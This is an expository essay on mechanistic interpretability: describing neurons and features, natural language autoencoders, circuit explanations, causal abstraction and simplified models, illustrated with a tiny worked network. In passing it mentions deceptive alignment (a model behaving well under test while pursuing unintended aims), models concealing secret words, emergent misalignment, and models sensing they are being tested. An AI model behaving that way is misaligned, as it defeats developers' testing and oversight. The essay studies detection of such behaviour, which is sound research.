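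The same test works on the small network if b stays at 1 and only a varies. Patching h1 from the run with a = 1 into the run with a = 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, and patching in the other direction changes it from 1 to 0. Both times the output matches the run the patch came from, so h1 passes, and so does h2. h4 fails because patching it in either direction leaves the output unchanged. So the same description fits three units, but only two of them pass the test.

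The researchers gave GPT-2 XL tasks that depended on numbers, verbs, times or places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task, they patched the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions that mentioned the relevant concept. On most tasks, this worked about as well as patching the same number of neurons chosen at random. For numbers it worked better than random selection, but still far worse than patching neurons chosen because they were more active on the relevant words in the test inputs than on other words.

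That last comparison makes it harder to conclude that observation in general failed. Choosing neurons by how well their activations separate two groups of words is close to a graded version of the gnostic neuron query, and it did find neurons that mattered, though it had the advantage of using the test inputs. The problem seems to have been the written descriptions. Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to describe. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching one neuron alone was enough.

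### Describing a feature by its effects

A description can cover what happens once a unit is active instead of what activates it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend describing both if possible. They also recommend treating any description as a hypothesis until it has been tested, partly because the usual evidence, a list of inputs that strongly activate the unit, is easy to misread. People can find a plausible theme in such a list even for an arbitrary direction in activation space. In one case the paper cites, human annotators gave the same directions in a language model very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

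For the small network both kinds of description fit in one table:

| Unit | What it responds to | What it does to the output unit's total |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | a | Raises it by 1 |
| h2 | a | Raises it by 1 |
| h3 | b | Raises it by 2 |
| h4 | a | Lowers it by 1 |

Going by inputs, h4 belongs with h1 and h2. Going by effects, it stands alone, and h3 joins the other two.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of description on about 12,000 features from four language models. Most of the features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The standard method describes a feature from the inputs that activate it most. The researchers added two methods that start from the output. The first multiplies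 the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary, then lists the highest- and lowest-scoring words. This is like reading the weights 1, 1, 2 and −1 off the small network. The second clamps the feature at a high value on random prompts and lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

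The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. This test is much more lenient than the gnostic neuron query, in which a single wrong input disqualifies a unit. For the output test, the researchers had the model under study write text with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. A language model judge then had to pick which of the three texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

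Descriptions from inputs generally did better on the input test, and descriptions from outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins. Combining the sources usually worked best on both. Even good results on the output test reached only about 66% for features of the residual stream, the running state that every layer reads and adds to, and 45–50% for features of the perceptron layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy. Its results also depend on how strongly a feature is changed, so they used several strengths and matched them by how much they disturbed the model's predictions.

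The researchers also read pairs of input and output descriptions for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. The output description was a broader version of the input description in 23%, each described a different aspect of the feature in another 23%, and the two had no clear relation in 13%. For example, one feature is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words to do with war. Neither description alone gives much idea of the feature's role, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

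Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature that seemed to respond to nothing. Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their dataset activates it, and in some of the autoencoders as many as 29% of features were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions to write new prompts for a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled residual-stream features and 9.1% of those in the perceptron layers. For most of the features that activated, a single word or word fragment after the start marker was enough.

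### Text written from activations

The descriptions so far each cover one unit or feature across many inputs, while a newer approach describes the whole state of a layer on one input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained two language-model modules together. The verbalizer receives a layer's activation at one position in a text and writes a short passage about it. The reconstructor reads only that passage and outputs an estimate of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate close to the original.

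Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the usual measure of success. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, then

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

An exact reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. Three of Anthropic's Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

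One objection is that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. The hidden layer of the small network has four possible states, one for each input. Two people could agree to call these states Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. When one looks at the hidden units and says "Thursday", the other writes down 1, 1, 1, 1, and they score a perfect 1 without having described anything. In practice, the verbalizer first learns from summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty keeps its style close to that starting point. This training and penalty make a private code less likely, but they don't test whether the text is true.

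An early result supports the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev in which the generated text was matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers did better at sorting the same activations into categories, and the paper quotes Chalnev's view that the high figure mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

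Critics have also suggested that a verbalizer might only reword the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers good evidence that this is not all it does. It used versions of a model that each conceal a different secret word. When three of them read identical text, a verbalizer trained only on the original model wrote a different answer for each, so the difference must have come from the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the difference between such a model's activations and the original's was enough to recover the secret word in most cases. The method was worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly.

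The text can contain information that the model fails to report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to judge traits such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model was more accurate when it read text made from four to eight of its own activations than when it read the document itself.

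Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test much like the patching test for neurons. While Claude was writing a couplet, the verbalizer's text mentioned a plan to end the line on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The line ended on "mouse" about half the time, so the text had described something that influences the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments can show a causal connection, but they argue that the name given to a state may still be wrong. For example, a state described as the model's belief that someone is testing it might instead track artificial wording in the prompt.

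### Description length

The days-of-the-week code is very short, but the length of a description depends partly on what the reader already knows. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities in an account from its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down given some background knowledge. A unit that is either active or inactive on each of four input combinations can follow any of 2⁴ = 16 patterns, so specifying its pattern takes 4 bits, and specifying the patterns of all four hidden units takes 16 bits. If the reader already knows that every hidden unit copies one of the two inputs, 1 bit per unit is enough.

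The two measures can disagree. Naming one feature takes 14 bits from a list of 16,384 and 16 bits from a list of 65,536. Naming ten active features therefore takes 140 bits with the shorter list and 160 with the longer, though the count is ten both times. The longer list saves bits only if it reduces the number of active features to eight or fewer (ignoring how strongly each feature is active). Exceptions also lengthen a description. To describe h1 correctly, "detects a and b together" needs a note that h1 is also active when a = 1 and b = 0, so "detects a" is shorter.

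But a short description of a network can be useless for understanding it. Ordinary software can often compress a network's weight file and later restore every weight exactly. Yet nobody can tell what any unit responds to from the compressed file, and unpacking it only returns the original weights. The software exploits repetition in the numbers, which may have nothing to do with what the units detect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, but for a person to benefit, the regularity has to be in a form she can think with, as Cao and Yamins require. Description length is useful mainly for choosing between statements that are already true and readable.

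### "What" without "why"

A catalogue of a model's features may explain little, even if it is accurate and readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers who count and categorise features with a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the species evolved or interact. They think a scientific explanation should answer a "why" question, and by that standard a description is a weak explanation at best.

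The reply is that a description answers a different question, which is what a part does. The objection would be fair if someone offered "h1 detects a" as the reason for an output. When a = 1 and b = 0, h1 is active and the network outputs 0. When a = b = 1, h1 is also active, but the network outputs 1. The description is true in both cases, so it can't explain why the outputs differ.

The line between description and explanation is not perfectly sharp, however. "Detects a" explains why h1 is active on a given input, even though it doesn't explain the output. Someone with both kinds of description for all four hidden units, along with the bias of −2, can combine them to explain the network's output on every input. This is easy here because every hidden unit feeds straight into the output, but in a network with many layers, combining the descriptions could take most of the effort.

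A description can also be useful before anyone has an explanation. Šekrst and Geld recount that the verbalizer's text for early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt indicated this. The text did not explain why, but it helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace the cause to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but left the responses in the original language.

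## Explanation: saying why the network behaves as it does

An explanation answers a "why" question, such as why the small network outputs 1 when a = b = 1. The answer has to connect the network's parts with its output, so a true description of one unit is not enough. Philosophers of science disagree about what that connection should be.

### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise this model and give the example of the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. They contrast it with the statement that everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Even if true, that statement describes a coincidence, so it can't explain why a particular member is bald.

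The small network's weights, the rule each unit follows and the input a = b = 1 together imply a total of 1 and therefore an output of 1. A shorter deduction also works, and it doesn't mention any hidden unit. The output is 1 whenever a + 2b − 2 is above 0, and here that expression equals 1. One could deny that this general premise is a law, because ablating h1 makes it false, but otherwise Hempel and Oppenheim's model gives no reason to look inside the network. Anyone could also have used either deduction to predict the output before running the network, which fits the two philosophers' view that explanation and prediction have the same structure.

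In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, by identifying factors that would change the outcome if someone intervened on them. The full sum lets us answer such questions about both the inputs and the hidden units, while the formula a + 2b − 2 lets us answer them only about the inputs. On this account, an explanation is better the more of these questions it answers.

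In a third tradition, which Craver and others developed for biology, researchers look for the organised parts that produce a phenomenon. Kästner and Crook apply this approach to neural networks in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They give the example of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would point to the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand.

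Kästner and Crook's main example is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, and traced connections back from the curve detectors to the input. They found that simple edge filters feed units for rudimentary lines, which feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters but takes only a few sentences to describe.

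The neurons might instead have been detecting a limited set of curved objects. To rule this out, the researchers tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the structure they had found, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this rebuilding as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

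The rebuilt network shows that the proposed organisation is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that organisation, because a different arrangement might produce similar responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes mostly from the connections the researchers traced in the original network.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the search for mechanisms into a definition. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it is:

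- model-level: it concerns the neural network itself, not the software around it, such as a search tool or the procedure that picks each word from the network's probabilities;
- ontic: the things it mentions really exist in the network;
- causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, without gaps;
- falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

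The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) illustrates how these conditions differ. If someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, the account has steps but includes something that doesn't exist. If they say a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms, the atoms are real but the account has no steps. If they say a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated, they cite a law, as Hempel and Oppenheim wanted, but not the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart on average.

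The condition that entities be real is hard to check for features because researchers infer features from activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about that property, the network uses the information, and patching in a different activation can make the network misrepresent the property.

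In the small network, h1 passes all three tests for the property a = 1, because it copies a, and ablating or patching it can change the output. h4 also copies a, but it fails the test of use because ablating it changes none of the four outputs. Yet any explanation of why ablating h2 changes the output must mention h4. Testing one unit at a time can therefore miss parts that belong in the explanation.

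### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to aim for explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. If an explanation E implies activations *s*ᵢ at each layer *i*, and the network's real activations are *x*ᵢ, then E is explanatorily faithful over a dataset to the extent that *s*ᵢ matches *x*ᵢ at every layer. This definition assumes that the network has internal steps that an explanation can get right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of those steps the network's "ur-explanation".

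On a = b = 1, the hidden activations of the small network are 1, 1, 1, 1. The formula a + 2b − 2 gives the right output but no hidden activations, so it is only behaviourally faithful. With everything else set to zero, the circuit {h1, h3} gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and the circuit {h2, h3} gives 0, 1, 1, 0. Each matches the network at two of the four units.

If we compare only the units that a circuit includes, every circuit in this network matches perfectly, including these two, because each hidden unit gets its value directly from the input regardless of what else is missing. The comparison is therefore informative only if it also covers the units that a circuit leaves out.

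A full list of the network's activations would be exact, but nobody would learn much from reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the right amount of detail depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe may need a much more exact explanation than someone who wants to monitor or steer it.

Explanations of large networks are usually stated in terms of concepts, so researchers can't check them just by comparing two lists of numbers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent the concepts given in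 the explanation. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. This argument depends on wrong explanations being unlikely to pass the tests, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers actually run may be much too weak.

### Whether a sufficient circuit explains

Suppose a researcher offers {h1, h3} as the reason the network outputs 1 on a = b = 1. Her argument might have these premises:

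1. Run alone, {h1, h3} gives the same output as the network.
2. If a circuit is enough to produce the output alone, it is also enough inside the network.
3. Each unit in the circuit makes a difference to the output.
4. No unit outside the circuit makes a difference.
5. No other circuit has an equally good claim.

The circuit is sufficient in the sense that it gives the right output alone. But it is not enough inside the network, because h4 is also active there and would cancel h1's contribution if h2 were missing.

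Both units in the circuit, h1 and h3, make a difference, whether the circuit runs alone or inside the network. However, h2, which is outside the circuit, also makes a difference, since ablating it changes the network's output to 0.

The claim that {h1, h3} has no equal is also false. Units h1 and h2 have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so any evidence for {h1, h3} has an exact counterpart for {h2, h3}.

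To compare the two circuits as explanations, we can treat each as a claim that the output is 1 exactly when both of its units are intact. There are sixteen ways to ablate the hidden units of the full network, including ablating none. The two claims disagree about four of them:

| Hidden units ablated | Actual output | Claim for {h1, h3} | Claim for {h2, h3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
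| h1 and h4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 and h4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each claim is right about two of these four cases and all of the other twelve, for a total of fourteen out of sixteen. That is only two more than always answering 0 would get right. Merging the claims into "h3 and at least one of h1 and h2" still gives only fourteen, because the merged claim is wrong when h1 alone or h2 alone is ablated.

The rule that gets all sixteen cases right requires h3 to be intact. It also requires at least one of h1 and h2 to be intact if h4 is ablated, and both if h4 is intact. The rule therefore depends on h4, which is in neither minimal circuit.

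A sufficient circuit answers Adolfi and colleagues' question of which units are enough to cause the behaviour in isolation, but only some of Woodward's questions about the full network. Leaving out h2 gives the false impression that h1 has a special role, when both do exactly the same job. All ordinary explanations leave something out, such as the oxygen when people say that a spark caused a fire, but oxygen is a background condition and h2 is not.

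### Necessary circuits

One way to deal with rival circuits is to look for what they have in common. Adolfi and colleagues therefore define the necessary circuit. Given a network and a size limit k, the searcher must return a set of at most k units that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, or report that none exists. (As before, only hidden units count, since any input or the output unit would qualify trivially.)

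On a = b = 1, {h3} is a necessary circuit because h3 belongs to all four sufficient circuits. The set {h1, h2} is also a necessary circuit because it shares h1 with {h1, h3}, h2 with {h2, h3}, and both units with {h1, h2, h3} and the set of all four hidden units. With k = 1 the only correct answer is {h3}, and with k = 2 either set is correct.

In their table of uses, Adolfi and colleagues describe the necessary circuit with the question "Which neurons are part of all circuits for a behavior?" A figure caption similarly describes units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. The formal definition admits both {h3} and {h1, h2}, but these descriptions fit only {h3}, since neither h1 nor h2 belongs to every sufficient circuit.

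The formal definition is also the one that fits the promised use of necessary circuits, which is that ablating one breaks every sufficient circuit. If removing {h1, h2} from a sufficient circuit left a circuit that was still sufficient, that circuit would share no member with {h1, h2}, which contradicts the definition. Under the glosses, there might also be no necessary circuit to find. If a network had two sufficient circuits with no hidden unit in common, no unit would belong to both, but a set with one unit from each might still meet the formal definition.

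Together, {h3} and {h1, h2} explain that the network can output 1 only if at least one unit carries b and at least one unit with a positive weight carries a. Neither minimal sufficient circuit shows this. The two conditions are not enough, because the circuit {h1, h3, h4} meets both and outputs 0. On the other three inputs, the small network has no necessary circuit, because the empty circuit is sufficient there and no set can share a member with it.

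### How many explanations one network can have

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are similarly identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets a given standard.

They trained perceptrons small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or". They searched for explanations in two ways:

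- In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit alone and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each kept unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates fitted both the activations and each other.
- In the algorithm-first search, they started with a combination of gates that computes "exclusive or". They then looked for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates when the researchers intervened on them.

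The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second search tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit is defined here by its connections as well as its units, so two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. Finding the same algorithm in two places, as with {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}, is also a less serious problem than finding two different algorithms. But the two algorithms that passed the second search take different steps to reach the same result, so the explanations disagree about how the network computes it as well as where.

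When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These figures exclude networks for which a search found nothing, and the larger circuit-first counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search.

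The researchers also looked for conditions that would reduce the number. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced it, possibly because the network had fewer units to spare for each gate, but the decline was significant only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of readings.

Finally, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the problem is not confined to networks that compute a single gate. These networks are still tiny compared with language models. The researchers accept that the result may differ at that scale, but they want anyone who thinks it does to show why.

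Conflicting explanations have already appeared in published research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two groups, Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, who produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. To choose between rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend comparing their virtues, chiefly simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change makes it worse. In their formula, it has to be at a local maximum of

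log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation to which people keep adding exceptions does badly because each exception increases its complexity.

Such virtues can separate many rivals, but not {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}, which are equally accurate and complex. Nothing in the network favours one over the other, so the best explanation should mention both. Méloux and colleagues similarly found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

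Some philosophers would not expect a unique explanation. Physicists can describe mechanics with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, which posit different underlying entities but give the same predictions. People may also explain the same thing differently because they have different aims or want different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this harmless kind of variety by fixing the aim and the way of simplifying in advance.

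They suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know the steps the network took to reach its output, because two incompatible accounts of those steps can't both be right.

### Causal abstraction

The algorithm-first search is based on causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Under this approach, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this using a map that translates every state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Every algorithm state must have at least one network state that translates into it, and every permitted intervention on the algorithm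 must have a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

We can test this on the small network. Suppose the algorithm stores a in a variable P and b in a variable Q, then outputs 1 if both are 1. A researcher guesses which hidden units hold P. She runs the network on one input and patches those units with their activations from another input, where a has the value a′. She makes the same change in the algorithm by setting P to a′. The four inputs give sixteen ordered pairs, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

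| Units taken to hold P | Output unit's total after patching | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | a′ + 2b − 2 | 100% |
| h2 | a′ + 2b − 2 | 100% |
| h1 and h2 | 2a′ − a + 2b − 2 | 100% |
| h1, h2 and h4 | a′ + 2b − 2 | 100% |
| h4 | 2a − a′ + 2b − 2 | 75% |
| h1 and h4 | a + 2b − 2 | 75% |
| h2 and h4 | a + 2b − 2 | 75% |

The test correctly rejects h4 as the place where the network holds P. But a score of 75% is no better than the researcher would get without intervening at all. Patching should change the output on four of the sixteen pairs, and the last three guesses are wrong on all four.

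Four of the guesses pass perfectly, so the location of P is not unique. Méloux and colleagues hope that a stricter use of causal abstraction would help by requiring the explanation to account for all the network's states, but that requirement is not enough here. If h1 holds P, the researcher can assign h2, h3 and h4 to Q. When she patches those three together, the contributions of h2 and h4 cancel, and the outputs still agree with the algorithm on every pair. To object that h2 and h4 have nothing to do with b, she needs a description of what they respond to.

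### When the map does the work

Features are often spread over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues let a researcher transform a layer's activations before choosing the part that holds each variable. The researcher intervenes on that part, then reverses the transformation to recover ordinary activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a suitable transformation. Most researchers use only linear transformations, in which each new coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of neuron activations.

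The definition does not require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any network can match any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof relies on assumptions they consider fairly weak. One is that different inputs produce different hidden activations, so no information about the input is lost.

In the small network, for example, the hidden layer has a different state for each input: 0000, 1101, 0010 and 1111. A researcher might claim that the network computes "and" by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether exactly one is, then outputting 1 if the first is true and the second is false. No hidden unit encodes either answer, but a sufficiently flexible map can compute both from the layer's state.

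To make "exactly one" true when a = b = 1, the researcher can use the map to replace 1111 with 1101. The network then outputs 0, as the supposed algorithm requires. The intervention succeeds because the map contains the steps that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments confirmed that this problem arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated an earlier study by Geiger and colleagues, in which small networks judged whether two pairs of items were of the same type, either both equal or both unequal. With restricted maps, the first layer had been easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later ones. With more powerful maps, this difference vanished, and the maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. On indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something, maps for randomly initialised language models reached 100%.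 Because these models were untrained, the score could not show that they had learned the algorithm.

The most obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which prevents the trivial matches. But this assumes that networks encode the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they encode some concepts nonlinearly. Researchers who restrict the map may therefore miss an algorithm that the network uses, but without the restriction they may find algorithms it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks.

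Another reply is that every method needs assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point about sparse autoencoders, which rely on the assumptions that features are linear and that few are active at once. On this view, causal abstraction is no worse than other methods in this respect, provided that researchers state their assumptions and have independent reasons for them. That seems right, but it means that a high score alone can't establish explanatory faithfulness. Passing a test is evidence against coincidence only if wrong explanations would usually fail it, which they wouldn't if the map is unrestricted.

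Makelov and colleagues objected that distributed alignment search can activate dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of Wu and colleagues' reply was that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. This may be a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't show that the explanations describe what the network does when nobody intervenes.

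The most promising evidence comes from Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, in which simpler maps became enough for a perfect score on indirect object identification as training progressed. Training therefore seems to change how closely a network's own organisation fits the algorithm, even though perfect scores are possible before training. Researchers could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and count only the improvement over that copy as evidence for the explanation.

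## Prediction: saying what the network will do on new inputs

A prediction states what a network will do before anyone has seen it do it. The network's output is easiest to predict on inputs much like those already studied, such as a familiar sentence with new names in it. Unfamiliar inputs, such as the same sentence in another language, are harder. Predictions can also cover what the network would do if a unit failed or somebody altered it. A method that predicts one of these well can still be bad at predicting the others.

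### What a look inside has to add

Since anyone can run a network and get its exact output, a prediction from the internals has to offer something that a run doesn't.

Predicting what a network will do, instead of running it to find out, might save work when the question concerns millions of inputs. A prediction might also cover inputs that nobody has thought of trying, or come with a proof. It might give a warning before the network goes into use, which matters most when people would rather not create the situation in question to see what happens. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey that people build ever more powerful systems without knowing how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. They also warn that tests of behaviour alone are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

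People also want to know whether an output will be correct. Running the network doesn't settle this unless they already have the right answer.

### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

When a = 1 and b = 0, the small network outputs 0. The circuit {h1} has a total of 1 − 2 = −1 on that input, so it also outputs 0. A researcher who tried only this input might trust the circuit. The table compares {h1} with {h1, h3} on all four inputs, and the last column gives the full network's output with h2 ablated.

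| a | b | Network | {h1} alone | {h1, h3} alone | Network without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit {h1} does not take b as input, and its total never rises above −1. It fails when a and b are both 1. It is right on the other three inputs, but always predicting 0 would be just as accurate.

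The circuit {h1, h3} predicts all four outputs, but as an account of the network's working parts, it wrongly implies that removing h2 changes nothing. Testing the circuit on more inputs would not expose this mistake, because its total always equals the network's. Someone would have to intervene on the network to find the mistake.

### Prediction under damage

Adolfi and colleagues turn this last sort of prediction into the circuit robustness query:

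Let M be a multi-layer perceptron, H a set of its units, x an input, and k a whole number between 1 and the size of H.

The answer is "yes" if removing any set of up to k units from H leaves the output on x unchanged, and "no" otherwise.

Let a = b = 1, H = {h1, h4} and k = 1. The answer is "no", because removing h1 alone changes the output. But if h4 had already been removed, removing h1 would not change the output, since {h2, h3} is sufficient. So predicting the effect of removing h1 requires knowing whether h4 is still present. With k = 2 the answer is still "no", even though removing both units leaves the output unchanged, because the query also covers removing h1 alone.

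On this input, the answer is "yes" only when H = {h4}. On the other three inputs, every circuit is sufficient, so the answer is "yes" even when H contains all four hidden units and k = 4. An engineer who tested for damage only on those three inputs would conclude that the network could survive any damage to its hidden units.

A "yes" is a strong prediction because it rules out every harmful combination up to the limit. Confirming it can take many tests, since there are 1,350 ways to remove one, two or three units from an H of twenty. Adolfi and colleagues therefore see the query as practical when H is reasonably small. They relate it to the search for false negatives, units that a circuit search leaves out even though they affect behaviour. For the circuit {h1, h3}, h2 is a false negative.

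### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network because the original is too complicated to follow. What they learn helps them predict the original only if the two still agree on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The models reached perfect accuracy on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, and nearly perfect accuracy on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting, they were right about 75% of the time.

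The researchers then simplified the attention in the second layer in three ways. An attention head computes two lists of numbers for each position, a query and a key. Each position draws information mainly from positions whose keys match its query. The first simplification kept only the few directions along which keys and queries varied most. The second replaced each key or query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. The third left the keys and queries unchanged but made each position read only from the position whose key best matched its query.

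With just four directions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect, so a researcher who relied on it would have predicted failures that didn't happen. The version with all-or-nothing attention matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so a researcher who relied on that version would have thought the original more reliable than it was.

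The simplified keys and queries seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer detail that the original model used on unfamiliar strings. There are two likely reasons. First, the researchers chose the directions from a sample of training strings, which may have lacked information that matters only on other strings. Adding unfamiliar strings to the sample would help. Second, a feature can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variation in activations, and this is harder to fix. In a small perceptron described in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the two directions of greatest variation were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

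The problem also appeared on ordinary code, though less uniformly. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had never seen. But agreement was no lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. The worst results were on words repeated from earlier in the function, where simplifying a single head lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unseen languages. That head seems to copy earlier text.

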